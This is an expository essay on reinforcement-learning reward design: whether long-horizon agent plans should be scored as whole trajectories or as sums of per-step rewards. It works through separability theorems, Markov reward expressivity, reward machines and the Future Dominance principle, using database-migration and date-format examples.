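# Scoring long-horizon AI plans as wholes or by their time slices

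## What is being scored, and the two ways to score it

An AI planning agent is a computer system that works towards a result through a series of actions, where early actions change what it can do later. Examples include a chess program and a language model that edits code, runs the tests, reads the errors and tries again. Such a system needs a way to rank the courses of events it might bring about, usually by giving each one a number. A designer can score the finished course of events as a whole, or score each step, hour or day separately and add up the results. Most work in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, adds up the scores for each step.

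The two methods often rank plans identically, which is partly why people seldom say which one they mean. But the rankings can differ, and plans with more steps leave more room for this.

### States, actions, trajectories and horizon

*Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 1999) introduces the standard vocabulary with an office robot that fetches the mail, brings coffee on request and tidies the lab. A *state* describes the situation at one moment, including where the robot is, whether mail is waiting and how messy the lab is. An *action* is something the robot can do, such as moving to the next room. Each action leads to a new state with some probability, since the robot sometimes fails to move and mail arrives unpredictably. A *trajectory*, usually written τ, is the whole sequence of states and actions from the start of a run to its end. A *time slice* is one step of the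 trajectory, considered separately. The *horizon* is the number of steps over which the plan runs and is scored. A *policy* is a rule that picks the next action based on what the robot has observed so far.

The robot may miss much of what happens. Boutilier and colleagues still judge its performance on the trajectory, so a letter that sat in the mailroom counts against the robot even if the robot never observed it.

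Nothing so far makes one trajectory better than another. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) separates description from scoring by first defining a decision process with only states, actions and transition probabilities, then adding a reward function. We score the trajectory, and two people can agree on every fact about it and still score it by different rules.

"Horizon" has a second use that is easy to confuse with this one. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on language-model agents, defines a task's horizon as the number of decisions or interactions it requires. It distinguishes this from an agent's "time horizon", which measures capability by the length of task, in human working time, that the agent completes at a fixed success rate, such as 50%. A job that would take a person three days might take an agent an hour and several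 hundred steps.

For a long time, the choice between these two ways of scoring hardly mattered for language models. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes the older way of training them on human preferences as a decision problem with a horizon of one. The model receives a prompt, writes a response and gets a score, and the episode ends. The single slice is the whole, so the two methods can't disagree. Agents that search, call tools and act on the results have longer horizons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports a system that completes clearly specified pieces of research under human direction, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. Scoring work of that length requires deciding whether it is good because its parts are good.

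### Adding up the slices, or scoring the whole

The most general kind of score is a function U that takes a complete trajectory τ and returns a number, U(τ), which is higher for better trajectories. U can depend on anything in the trajectory, such as whether the last step undid the first, how long the longest delay was, or whether the job got done. A planner usually can't tell in advance which trajectory a policy will produce, so it picks the policy with the highest expected score, which is the sum of each possible trajectory's score multiplied by its probability.

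Additive scoring is more restrictive. It gives each step t a slice score r_t, which reinforcement learning calls a reward, and sums them:

V(τ) = Σ γ^t r_t = r_0 + γr_1 + γ²r_2 + …

The sum is the trajectory's *return*. The *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks the contribution of later steps. With γ = 1, the return is the plain total. A *Markov reward* depends only on the current state and action.

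Boutilier and colleagues give their robot 10 for every moment at which no mail is waiting and it is carrying none. In their example, a short run of six states, mail arrives, and the robot picks it up, carries it two rooms along and delivers it. The opening and closing states earn 10 each, so the return is 20. If every action other than staying put subtracts 1, the return falls to 16. With a discount factor of 0.9, the closing 10 adds only about 5.9, because it comes five steps after the start.

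One reason to discount is technical: if a trajectory goes on forever, its total reward may be infinite, and infinite totals can't be used to tell good policies from bad ones. Discounting keeps the totals finite. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) points out that a small γ also favours short routes to the goal, because it makes rewards in the far future nearly worthless. Boutilier and colleagues mention two more substantive justifications. An early reward may be worth more because one can invest it, or the process may have a 1 − γ chance of breaking down at each step, in which case the discounted sum is the expected total over an uncertain lifetime. Whether either justification holds depends on the situation.

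Every additive score is also a whole-trajectory score, because U can be a sum over the steps. But a whole-trajectory score may not be additive, depending on how the state is described. For example, an AI might be told never to let mail sit in the mailroom for more than ten minutes. A snapshot of a letter in the tray doesn't show how long it has been there, so no score for that snapshot can capture the rule. If the state description includes the waiting time, the rule can be scored as a sum over the steps.

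The attraction of additive scoring is largely practical. Writing down a score for every possible trajectory is impractical for all but tiny problems, whereas a reward for each state and action is often easy to specify. Additive scoring also simplifies computation when the agent can observe the full state, because the best next action then depends only on the current state and the stage the process has reached, so the agent can forget everything earlier. These practical advantages give little reason to believe that the goodness of a plan is actually a sum over its steps.

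### Patch and Finish

Suppose a company gives an agent five days to migrate a database from an old server to a new one, and the agent can choose between two plans. Under *Patch*, it fixes whatever annoys the staff about the old database. They get 2 units of use from it every day, but the data are still on the old server at the end of day five. Under *Finish*, the agent migrates the database. This slows everything down, so the staff get only 1 unit of use a day, but the migration is complete at the end of day five.

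| Plan | Use each day | Use over five days | Completed move | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 2 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Finish | 1 | 5 | 8 | 13 |

Patch scores higher on daily use, 10 to 5, and it is better on every day. If the completed move is worth 8, Finish scores higher overall, 13 to 10, and any value above 5 would also put it ahead. So someone who scores each day by how much use staff get from it will recommend Patch, while someone who scores the five days as a whole, including the completed move, will recommend Finish.

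An obvious way to remove the disagreement is to count the 8 on day five. The slice scores for Finish are then 1, 1, 1, 1 and 9, which sum to 13, so slice scoring agrees with scoring the plan as a whole. Patch is also no longer better every day. This changes only the day on which the 8 is recorded, and nothing about the servers or the staff.

When the discount factor is below 1, the winning plan can depend on whether the 8 belongs to day five or to the five days as a whole. If it belongs to day five, it is discounted along with everything else that day. Finish still wins at γ = 0.9, by about 9.3 to 8.2, but Patch wins narrowly at γ = 0.8, by 6.72 to 6.64. If the 8 belongs to the five days as a whole, there is no t to put in the exponent, so only daily use is discounted. Patch can never lead by more than 5 on daily use, so Finish wins at any discount factor.

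Engineers often assign rewards to steps in this way. Zhang and colleagues' formula for agents gives a task reward on completion, a smaller reward for progress at a step, and zero otherwise, and takes a discounted sum of these rewards. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) gives a reward for success at the last step and zero at every other step. *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (2026) writes the reward as a function of the entire trajectory, R(τ), which the agent receives when the episode ends. The formulas in these two 2026 papers are formally a slice score and a whole-trajectory score, respectively, but the arithmetic is the same when there is no discounting.

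Whether the 8 *may* go on day five depends on what it stands for. If it is a fee that the client pays on delivery, it belongs there. If it is the money the company will save on server costs from day six onwards, it falls after the five-day horizon, and ordinary slice scores would include it if the horizon were a year. The case is harder if the 8 reflects the migration being finished rather than abandoned. The work on day one was as necessary for that as the work on day five, so it's hard to say why the last day should count as the one that went better.

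### Three questions about a score

Asking whether to score whole plans or their time slices combines at least three questions: what makes a plan good, what signal should train the agent, and what the agent computes when it chooses.

What makes a plan good is a question about value, and the company with the database would face it even if it employed people to do the work. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) examines the computer scientist Richard Sutton's claim that everything we mean by goals and purposes comes down to maximising an expected sum of rewards. When the designer and the agent are distinct, the paper starts from the designer's preferences over histories and the probabilities of getting them. The designer then sends the agent a reward signal meant to reflect those preferences. In this account, the ranking of histories comes first, and whether any sum of rewards can reproduce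 it is a separate question.

According to *Controllable AI* (2026), training can't use what a human ultimately wants, because nobody can observe that directly. It uses a learned substitute, most often a *reward model*, which is a function fitted to recorded preferences. Engineers also want the agent to learn from the signal. Chen and colleagues reviewed 1,547 papers and found that a single reward or a pass/fail check at the end becomes less informative as tasks get longer, and that researchers respond by creating signals for individual steps. This is a good reason to reward an agent day by day, regardless of how one values the individual days.

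The discount factor can belong to either question. *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Methods in Character Animation* (2022) notes that one can treat γ as part of the problem, where the designer wants the discounted sum, or as an aid to training, where the designer wants the undiscounted total. The number in the code is the same in both cases. In the database example, a designer who set γ to 0.8 only to stabilise training would have taught the agent to prefer Patch, even though the designer never judged it the better plan.

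When the agent chooses, it computes something different again. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes the reward function as giving feedback to a neural network *during training*. After training, the network may run without one. It might search through plans and compare them, or simply produce the kind of action that earned reward before. It might also estimate, at each step, how likely the job is to succeed eventually. This estimate is tied to a particular step, but it isn't a slice score, because it forecasts the rest of the trajectory rather than measuring how good things are now.

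The same paper distinguishes two ways training can go wrong, one for each of these questions. In goal misspecification, the reward fails to capture what the designer wanted. In goal misgeneralisation, the reward may be fine, but the trained system pursues something else. Some models rule out goal misgeneralisation by assumption. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), whose example is a coding agent that maintains a company's software, assumes that the agent's policy maximises the expected value of the stand-in reward. That may be a reasonable idealisation of a very capable agent, but it presupposes that the agent chooses by the score used to train it.

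These questions are separate, so it is consistent to answer "wholes" about value and "slices" about training. The company's manager might hold that only the completed migration matters, but train the agent on daily test results because it learns faster that way, and deploy a system that picks each command by forecasting whether the migration will be completed. Someone else might think the value of the five days is the sum of the daily use, but train the agent with a single number on the last day because the usage figures arrive only then.

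We can't treat an answer to one question as an answer to another. In training, engineers put the task reward on the final step. From this we can infer that assigning the 8 to day five is convenient, and perhaps that it produces agents that finish migrations, but not that the completed move made day five itself go better.

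## When the value of a whole plan is a sum over its steps

A designer who wants Finish to beat Patch can assign the 8 to day five and add up the values of the days. But for some rankings of plans, no numbers assigned to the steps add up to the right order. Around 1960, economists worked out which rankings can be expressed as sums, mostly with streams of consumption and income in mind. Reinforcement learning researchers have since done the same for agents that act under uncertainty.

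### Separability

A ranking of plans is *separable* if, for any set of times, the ranking of what could happen at those times doesn't depend on what happens at the other times. For example, suppose two plans differ only on Tuesday and Wednesday. If the ranking is separable, which plan ranks higher doesn't depend on what happens on the other days.

Suppose the migration will take the company's database offline for a while. The company can have one long outage on Tuesday, or a short one on both Tuesday and Wednesday. After a quiet Monday, it prefers the two short ones. But if there was already an outage on Monday, it may prefer the long one, because the staff will put up with two bad days in a row but not three. This preference is sensible but not separable, because how the company ranks its options for Tuesday and Wednesday depends on what happened on Monday.

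Any ranking that comes from a sum over times is separable. If two plans agree on Monday, they have the same Monday term, which drops out of the comparison. The economist Gérard Debreu proved the converse for rankings that are complete, transitive and free of sudden jumps, provided that what happens matters at three or more times and the options at each time form a continuous range. If such a ranking is separable, there is a function v_t for each time such that one plan ranks above another exactly when its total, Σ v_t(x_t), is higher. (With only two times, a further condition is needed, since any score that rises with each of the two steps is separable, and many such scores aren't sums even after rescaling.) The ranking only partly fixes these functions, because multiplying them all by the same positive constant, or adding a different constant to each, leaves the ranking unchanged.

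Debreu's result doesn't connect Monday's function to Tuesday's. The economist Tjalling Koopmans connected them in 1960 with a condition called *stationarity*. Suppose two endless streams of outcomes have the same first period. Under stationarity, removing that period and moving everything else one period earlier doesn't change which stream is better.

If a sum Σ v_t(x_t) ranks the streams, stationarity implies exponential discounting. Stationarity requires the ranking to stay the same when every outcome is delayed by one period, so that v_1 scores x_0, v_2 scores x_1 and so on. The functions are unique apart from a common multiplier and separate constants, so v_{t+1} must be β times v_t, plus a constant we can drop, with the same β at every t. The weights are therefore 1, β, β² and so on, and β must be below 1 for the infinite sum to converge. With any other pattern of weights, delaying two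 plans equally can reverse their ranking. For example, if the first three weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.4, then 10 now beats 15 a period later, by 10 to 7.5, but when both are delayed by one period, the 15 wins by 6 to 5.

Stationarity gives the shape of the discounting but no reason to discount. Besides the reasons already given, a person might discount because their later self is less closely connected to their present one. Tannira and Bettencourt (2026) observe in *Why wait?* that people in reinforcement learning mostly pick the discount factor for computational convenience.

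Applying these theorems to an agent's plans raises two difficulties, the first of which is technical. Debreu's theorem applies when any option at one time can be combined with any option at another. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) point out in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* that trajectories don't allow this, since a robot that is in the mailroom at one step can't be at the far end of the building at the next, so they needed stronger axioms.

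The other difficulty is that the independence assumptions in this tradition exclude complementarity over time, as *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* notes. Complementarity means that having one thing now changes how much another is worth later. This is less common than it may seem. If an agent writes a test suite on Monday that saves trouble on Thursday, adding up the daily scores still works, because Thursday's score can count the saved trouble. The difficulty arises when Thursday's events would be the same either way but their worth still depends on what happened on Monday.

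### Two steps that should match

The simplest such case has two steps. The agent converts half of the customer records on day one and the other half on day two. Each day, it can write dates with the day first (A) or the month first (B). Either format is fine as long as the whole database uses it, so the plans AA and BB score 1, while AB and BA score 0. On day two, the agent describes its situation only as "half the records are left to convert".

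Suppose we could score the days separately, with a₁ and b₁ for using A or B on day one, and a₂ and b₂ for using them on day two. Then:

a₁ + a₂ = 1

b₁ + b₂ = 1

a₁ + b₂ = 0

b₁ + a₂ = 0

Adding the first two equations gives a₁ + b₁ + a₂ + b₂ = 2, but adding the last two gives a₁ + b₁ + a₂ + b₂ = 0. The sum can't equal both, so no step scores satisfy all the equations.

Neither discounting nor changing the numbers 1 and 0 removes the contradiction, because it follows from the ranking of the plans alone. If AA beats AB, then a₂ is greater than b₂, but if BB beats BA, then b₂ is greater than a₂. Discounting multiplies a₂ and b₂ by the same γ, so the contradiction remains.

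A designer can still get a best plan by rewarding A on both days, which leads the agent to produce AA. More generally, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh observe that a reward of +1 for the intended action and −1 for any other will make any chosen policy optimal, provided the policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state. But rewarding A on both days ranks the other plans wrongly, which matters when AA is no longer possible. Suppose someone else converted the first half of the records to B before the agent arrived. An agent trained to prefer A will use A for the rest and leave the company with a mixed database, when using B would have made it consistent.

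*Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, by Silviu Pitis, generalizes this result. For preferences that satisfy its axioms, and for any fixed discount factor below 1, exactly one reward function gives the correct values to the optimal policy and to every one-step departure from it. However, that reward function may reverse the order of policies further from the optimum. This is a drawback because an agent with limited abilities may never find the optimal policy.

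### What the theorems for agents assume

The results in reinforcement learning build on a theorem about gambles. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that a ranking of gambles meets four conditions exactly when it orders them by the expected value of some number u assigned to each outcome. The ranking must be complete and transitive. It must also be continuous, so that if one outcome is better than a second and the second is better than a third, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. Finally, it must satisfy *independence*, which means that mixing two gambles with the same third one, at the same odds, never changes which of them is better.

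This independence differs from separability because it concerns outcomes that exclude one another, such as a coin landing heads or tails, while separability concerns outcomes on different days, all of which happen. Applied to gambles over trajectories, the four conditions yield a score for each whole trajectory, and they are compatible with the date-format ranking. Scoring the individual steps requires further assumptions.

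Pitis ranks what he calls prospects, each of which pairs a starting state with a policy to follow from there. Four of his seven axioms are versions of the conditions above. The fifth makes the agent indifferent between two policies that differ only in situations that never arise. The sixth is *dynamic consistency*: the agent's present ranking of policies for use after some action must match its ranking once it has taken that action. By the seventh, following a policy for longer and longer before switching to another gets ever closer in value to following the first one for good. Pitis derives the following equation for the utility U of taking action a in state s and then following policy Π:

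U(s, aΠ) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) · E[U(s′, Π)]

The utility is a reward for the step, plus a positive multiplier times the expected utility from the next state, s′, onwards. The multiplier Γ acts as a discount factor, but it can vary with the state and the action, and it can exceed 1, provided that the future is still discounted in the long run. Earlier economists who reached the same equation capped the multiplier at 1, arguing that repeating a step with a larger one forever would make utilities grow without bound. Pitis replies that the agent may be unable to repeat the step. A chess program, for example, can't play the same pawn move three times in a row, so it makes no sense to ask how much it would value doing so.

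So the axioms don't lead to the fixed γ of standard practice. Pitis illustrates this with an agent that walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths, worth 100, 0 and 50. It can jump down to a lower path but can't climb back up. With a γ of 0.9, the step rewards that fit the best routes give two of the paths values of −30 and −20, which reverses their true order. Every other fixed γ also reverses them. The true values in the example satisfy all seven axioms, so they are rational by that standard.

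The assumption I'd question most isn't on the numbered list. Pitis calls it *Markov preference*, and it says that the ranking of prospects depends on neither the time nor the history. Dynamic consistency is hard to reject, since an agent that violates it makes plans it will later overturn. But together the two assumptions rule out the date-format ranking, in which the company wants day two to use the same format as day one, whether that was A or B. Under dynamic consistency, the company's ranking on day two must still depend on which format was used on day one. But the state on day two is the same either way, so Markov preference allows only one ranking. Pitis's remedy is to redefine the states so that two histories lead to the same state only if they end in the same original state and leave the same ranking of everything the agent could do next. This always restores Markov preference, though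 it may turn a finite set of states into an infinite one.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh rank gambles over trajectories directly and need only one extra axiom, *memorylessness*. If two futures start from the same state, then putting the same past in front of both never changes which is better. For a transition t (a state, an action and the state that follows) and a continuation τ, they prove that

u(t·τ) = r(t) + m(t) · u(τ)

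where m(t) is a positive multiplier. This is more than a sum, and the difference is easy to miss. Say the agent can copy data carelessly, which earns 1 for speed but has a multiplier of 0.1, because everything built on corrupt data is worth a tenth as much. Copying carefully earns 0 with a multiplier of 1. Afterwards the agent can do work worth 10 or work worth 9. Careless copying wins the first comparison taken alone, and the work worth 10 wins the second. Yet the two winners together come to 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 2, against 9 for the two losers.

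To get a plain sum, with every multiplier equal to 1, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh strengthen memorylessness to *additivity*. Under additivity, if two gambles have the same probability of leading to trajectories with a shared opening, replacing that opening in both with another that ends in the same state never changes which gamble is better, whatever else the gambles contain. They admit that the axiom is hard to interpret and suggest looking at one of its consequences, which is that a planner can ignore the parts of a plan that are already fixed and optimise each remaining part by itself. Careless copying violates this. A still stronger axiom, *path-obliviousness*, reduces a plan's value to the difference in value between its first and last states. It suits chess and freestyle swimming, where only the result counts, but not figure skating.

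Their case for memorylessness is that if the present state contains everything relevant to predicting the future, it should also contain everything needed to compare futures. I don't find this convincing. The format the agent used on day one doesn't affect what it can do on day two or what its actions will lead to. A state that omits the format can therefore be enough to predict the future perfectly, but that doesn't show it is enough to value the future.

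*Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, by Michael Bowling and colleagues, covers plain totals, discounted sums and average rewards in a single theorem, and allows for agents that observe only part of their surroundings. Its extra axiom is *temporal γ-indifference*. In the simplest case, γ is 1 for every transition. A fair coin decides which of two histories will happen, one wonderful and one dull, and someone must add an extra step, such as an hour's wait, to the start of one of them. Under the axiom, the agent doesn't care which history gets the wait, so the wait changes a history's value by the same amount in either case.

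For other values of γ(t), the axiom adjusts the odds. With A and B as any two gambles over histories, and ~ for indifference, it reads:

1/(1+γ(t)) (t·A) + γ(t)/(1+γ(t)) B ~ 1/(1+γ(t)) (t·B) + γ(t)/(1+γ(t)) A

Take expected utilities on both sides and multiply by 1 + γ(t):

u(t·A) + γ(t)u(B) = u(t·B) + γ(t)u(A)

Now let B be the empty history, with utility 0, and write r(t) for the utility of t alone. Then u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A), a reward plus a discounted future. Bowling and colleagues also prove the converse, so a ranking fits a Markov reward, with a discount factor between 0 and 1 that may vary from step to step, exactly when it satisfies the five axioms. They have formalised the theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Given the other four axioms, their axiom is equivalent to memorylessness if γ(t) may be any non-negative number. If γ(t) is always 1, it is equivalent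 to additivity. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) adapts the axiom to a fixed discount factor.

This is the axiom that fails in the date-format case. Let d be the utility of A on day two minus the utility of B on day two. After A on day one, switching the second day from B to A gains 1, so γ(A)·d = 1. After B on day one, the same switch loses 1, so γ(B)·d = −1. One of the two discount factors must therefore be negative, which the axiom forbids. Under the axiom, earlier steps can shrink the difference in value between later options but can never reverse which option is better.

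An objective with a constraint can violate independence. Suppose a designer wants the highest expected output subject to a limit on expected downtime. A plan that exceeds the limit on its own may meet it when a coin toss decides between that plan and a very safe one, so mixing each of two plans with the safe one can reverse their ranking. Bowling and colleagues also discuss a penalty on variance, where the agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random and then chooses 0 or 1 as its second reward. If the penalty is large enough, the agent should choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. The best second step then depends on the first reward, which is no longer part of the state.

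One can also give up continuity. A company that would not accept even a tiny chance of data loss for any gain in speed has preferences that no single number can represent. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) drops continuity but keeps memorylessness. Each step then gets a list of numbers, compared in order of priority, and a matrix replaces the multiplier. This can represent the company's preferences about data loss, but not the preferences in the date format example, which violate memorylessness.

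### Which tasks no Markov reward can express

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) starts from tasks instead of axioms. A designer, Alice, must convey a task to a learner, Bob, through a Markov reward alone. The task can be a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies that may leave some uncompared, or an ordering of trajectories of a given length. With the last kind, Alice can ask Bob to reach the goal safely within thirty steps or, failing that, to reach a halfway point within twenty. In the standard version of the first kind, a reward function expresses the task if all acceptable policies tie for the highest expected return and every other policy has a lower one.

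For each kind, Abel and colleagues prove that there are tasks and environments for which no Markov reward function expresses the task. Some tasks remain inexpressible even if Alice can also choose the discount factor, and others even if she can choose how actions change the state. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is the agent's position. A reward can express "always go north" or "always go east", but no reward for positions and moves ranks all four constant policies above all the mixtures. Another example has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are those that use each action in exactly one state. This is the date-format case with the 1s and 0s swapped. Any reward that makes those two policies optimal also makes the other two optimal.

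A third example is weaker evidence. In it, Alice accepts one policy and rejects another that differs only in a state the agent never reaches. Bowling and colleagues object that the two policies produce the same histories, so nobody who cares about what happens could prefer one to the other. I think they're right, so the case for a limit on Markov rewards should rest on the other two examples.

The paper also gives an algorithm that tests whether a reward exists for a given set of acceptable policies. It calculates how often each acceptable policy visits each state, giving later visits less weight. It does the same for the "fringe", the policies that differ from an acceptable one in exactly one action. The acceptable policies must all have the same expected return, and each fringe policy's must be lower by at least ε. A policy's expected return is a weighted sum of the unknown rewards, so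 these requirements are linear equations and inequalities. Linear programming, a standard method for optimising under such constraints, finds the largest possible ε. If it's positive, the algorithm outputs the rewards. Otherwise, it reports that none exist.

We can run the test by hand on the date formats. We need a₁ + a₂ to exceed a₁ + b₂ by at least ε, and b₁ + b₂ to exceed b₁ + a₂ by at least ε. Adding the two requirements cancels all four scores and leaves 0 ≥ 2ε. The largest possible ε is therefore 0, so no reward function meets both requirements with a positive ε.

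The algorithm runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows at a manageable rate as the problem gets larger. This guarantee no longer holds if Alice can choose only from a limited set of reward values, because a version of the problem is then NP-hard. Alice also has to know which environment Bob will work in, because some tasks have a suitable reward function in each of several environments but no single function that works in all of them.

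To test how common the failures are, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, in small environments that mostly had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting some of the sets were inexpressible, and the expressible share fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. I think this shows that inexpressible tasks aren't isolated oddities, but I wouldn't use it to estimate how often a designer will meet one, because random sets of policies are a poor guide to what people actually ask for.

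Rewards can express many more tasks if the acceptable policies don't have to tie. Suppose the company could tolerate month-first dates on at most one day, so that AA, AB and BA are acceptable and BB isn't. No daily rewards can make the first three tie without BB tying with them too. But a small penalty for each day of B ranks all three above BB, with AA highest. This is good enough if Alice doesn't mind Bob preferring AA to AB and BA.

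### Letting the state remember

The date-format problem disappears if the state on day two includes the format of the first half. Day one then scores 0 whatever the agent does, and day two scores as follows:

| State on day two | Write A | Write B |
|---|---|---|
| First half is in A | 1 | 0 |
| First half is in B | 0 | 1 |

The totals are 1 for AA and BB, and 0 for AB and BA. Adding one state gives day two four scores instead of two, so the four-equation proof no longer applies.

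The same method works far more generally. Boutilier and colleagues note that one can convert any model whose behaviour depends on a limited number of past states into a larger Markov model, and rewards that depend on the past allow a similar conversion. The practical problem is to include enough of the past in the state without including all of it.

A *reward machine*, which Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced in 2018, is one way to do this. It has a small number of memory states and runs alongside the environment. At each step it takes in a few labels for what is true where the agent stands, moves to its next memory state, and gives a reward. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (Verginis, Koprulu and colleagues, 2022) describes a workspace of ten squares where a robot earns 1 for bringing coffee to the office without running into an obstacle. The machine starts in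 a memory state for "no coffee yet". When the robot reaches the coffee, the machine moves to "has coffee", and when the robot then reaches the office, the machine gives a reward of 1 and moves to "done". If the robot hits an obstacle, the machine moves to "failed" and stays there. Entering the office earns 1 only in the "has coffee" state, so the reward depends on history. But the reward is Markov if the state includes both the square and the memory state, which gives at most 10 × 4 = 40 combinations.

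The machine depends on correct labels. In the same example, faulty sensors report an office in squares that have none, and Verginis and colleagues show that no reward machine using those labels could reproduce the true reward.

Temporal logic can express such rules as formulas. In *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)*, Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi (2017) use formulas for rules like "every request for coffee is eventually followed by coffee" or "the robot gets permission before each visit to a restricted area". An algorithm turns each formula into an automaton, which is much like a reward machine and tracks whether the trajectory so far satisfies the rule. Adding the automaton's memory to the state makes the reward Markov, so standard planning methods apply. Their construction yields the smallest such extension, and a designer can add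 new rules one at a time.

The memory a rule needs depends little on how many steps it covers. Suppose the agent converts the records in ten batches, each in format A or B, and all ten should use the same format. Before the last batch there are 2⁹ = 512 possible histories, but the state only has to record whether the batches so far are all A, all B or mixed. Now suppose there are twenty batches, and the second ten must repeat the sequence of formats in the first ten. At the halfway point each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences requires a different continuation, so the state has to distinguish all of them. The memory states of separate rules also multiply, so five unrelated rules with four states each can make the state space 4⁵ = 1,024 times larger. For the formulas of Brafman and colleagues, the worst-case size of the automaton is doubly exponential in the length of the formula, meaning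 that the exponent itself grows exponentially, though they add that the automata are usually of manageable size.

Temporal logic alone can't fully replace Markov rewards. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) finds an ordering of policies that reward machines and temporal logic can produce and Markov rewards can't, but it also finds orderings that Markov rewards can produce and temporal logic can't. A formula is either true or false of a trajectory, so when the environment and policies are deterministic, it sorts policies into at most two groups and can't put three in strict order. Reward machines avoid this limit because they assign numerical rewards.

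Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, describe a method from *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* that adds a "stock" to the state, a running record of what the agent has accumulated. The agent can then pursue goals such as keeping a total within a given range, where the value of one more unit depends on how many came before. Abel and Ho also compare eleven ways of specifying goals. Most of them, including temporal logic and average rewards, can express goals that Markov rewards can't, and most still allow dynamic programming, the step-by-step calculation that makes Markov rewards convenient. A designer can therefore add memory and still use dynamic programming, as long as there isn't too much memory.

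### Is a slice with a memory still a slice?

With enough memory in the state, step scores can reproduce any whole-trajectory score whatsoever. Bowling and colleagues give the recipe. Let the reward for transition t after history h be the change it makes to the utility of the history so far:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

The sum of these rewards along a trajectory equals the utility of the whole trajectory, measured from a starting point of zero, because all the other terms cancel. This method needs only the four conditions of von Neumann and Morgenstern. In general, though, the agent must remember its complete history to compute the rewards, which may be impossible for any real agent.

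Since the recipe works for every u, the claim that a plan's value is a sum over its steps rules out nothing until we restrict what a state may contain. Someone who says that value is additive, but adds a new item to the state to handle each counterexample, is describing a bookkeeping method that always works rather than defending a view about value.

A natural restriction is to let the score for a time slice depend only on what exists at that time. On day two, anyone who opened the database could see which format the first half of the records is in, so the score for day two can depend on it. The same goes for the coffee in the robot's hand. But suppose that two companies end the week with identical databases and staff, and that in one of them the agent kept a promise it made on Monday, while in the other it made no promise. There may be nothing on Friday that distinguishes the two. If Friday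 gets a higher score in the first company, the score measures how Friday completes the week, so it is a judgement about the whole trajectory even though it is assigned to a single slice.

The line between the two is blurry, because the promise may survive in a log file that exists on Friday. But hardly anyone who cares about the promise cares about the log file, and deleting the file wouldn't undo the promise. So it seems fair to ask whether the record matters in itself at that moment or only as evidence of something earlier.

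Even when the memory passes this test, the individual scores may mean less than they appear to. In the repaired date-format example, day one scored 0 and a match on day two scored 1. We could instead give day one ½ whatever the agent does, and day two ½ for a match and −½ for a mismatch. All four totals stay the same, so we can't tell from the ranking of two-day plans whether day one was worth nothing or half of the final result. Abel and Ho make the general point that a reward of 7 means nothing alone and gets its meaning from the preferences that the rewards jointly represent.

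The theorem of Bowling and colleagues fixes the step rewards, up to the choice of unit, because it starts from a ranking of histories of every length, including the history that stops after day one. To use the theorem, the company would have to say how good it is to convert half the records and then stop, compared with never starting. The company may well have an answer, but a ranking of finished migrations doesn't include that comparison.

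## Future Dominance: preferring the plan that is better at every later time

To add up slice scores, a planner needs a common scale on which a loss on Monday can cancel a gain on Thursday. Some comparisons don't seem to need one. If two plans have the same past, and one is at least as good as the other at every later time and better at some, it seems obvious that the planner should choose the better one. This principle, *Future Dominance*, requires much less than additivity, but people dispute some of its consequences. For example, it ranks Patch above Finish if daily use is all that makes a day good.

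### What the principle requires

Say that everything before time t is the same under plans x and y, and let g_s(x) be the slice score of x at time s. The weak version of Future Dominance is:

If g_s(x) ≥ g_s(y) for every s ≥ t, then x is at least as good as y.

The strict version adds that x is better than y if g_s(x) > g_s(y) for at least one such s.

Many rules satisfy these conditions. Suppose a person's well-being will be 0 today and 4 tomorrow. They can have a treat today that adds 4, a treat tomorrow that adds 5, or neither.

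| Plan | Today | Tomorrow | Total | Worst day | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Now | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Later | 0 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 3 |

The last column gives extra weight to bad days, because a square root grows more slowly as the number under it gets larger. Going from 0 to 4 adds 2 to the score, while going from 4 to 9 adds only 1.

Future Dominance ranks both treats above Neither. It doesn't rank Now against Later, since each is ahead on one day, and the rules in the table disagree about that pair. The totals and the square roots satisfy the strict version. The worst-day rule satisfies only the weak version, since it treats Later and Neither as equal, but it satisfies the strict one if it breaks ties by the second-worst day, then the third-worst, and so on. So one can accept Future Dominance without thinking that value is a sum over times.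 The plain worst-day rule isn't even separable, because raising tomorrow from 4 to 9 helps if today is at 6 but not if today is at 0.

The principle excludes rules under which a plan can score higher by giving up something good for the sake of a pattern. One such rule scores a plan by its total minus twice the gap between its best and worst days. Two days at 3 score 6, but a day at 3 and a day at 5 score only 4, so improving one day lowers the plan's score.

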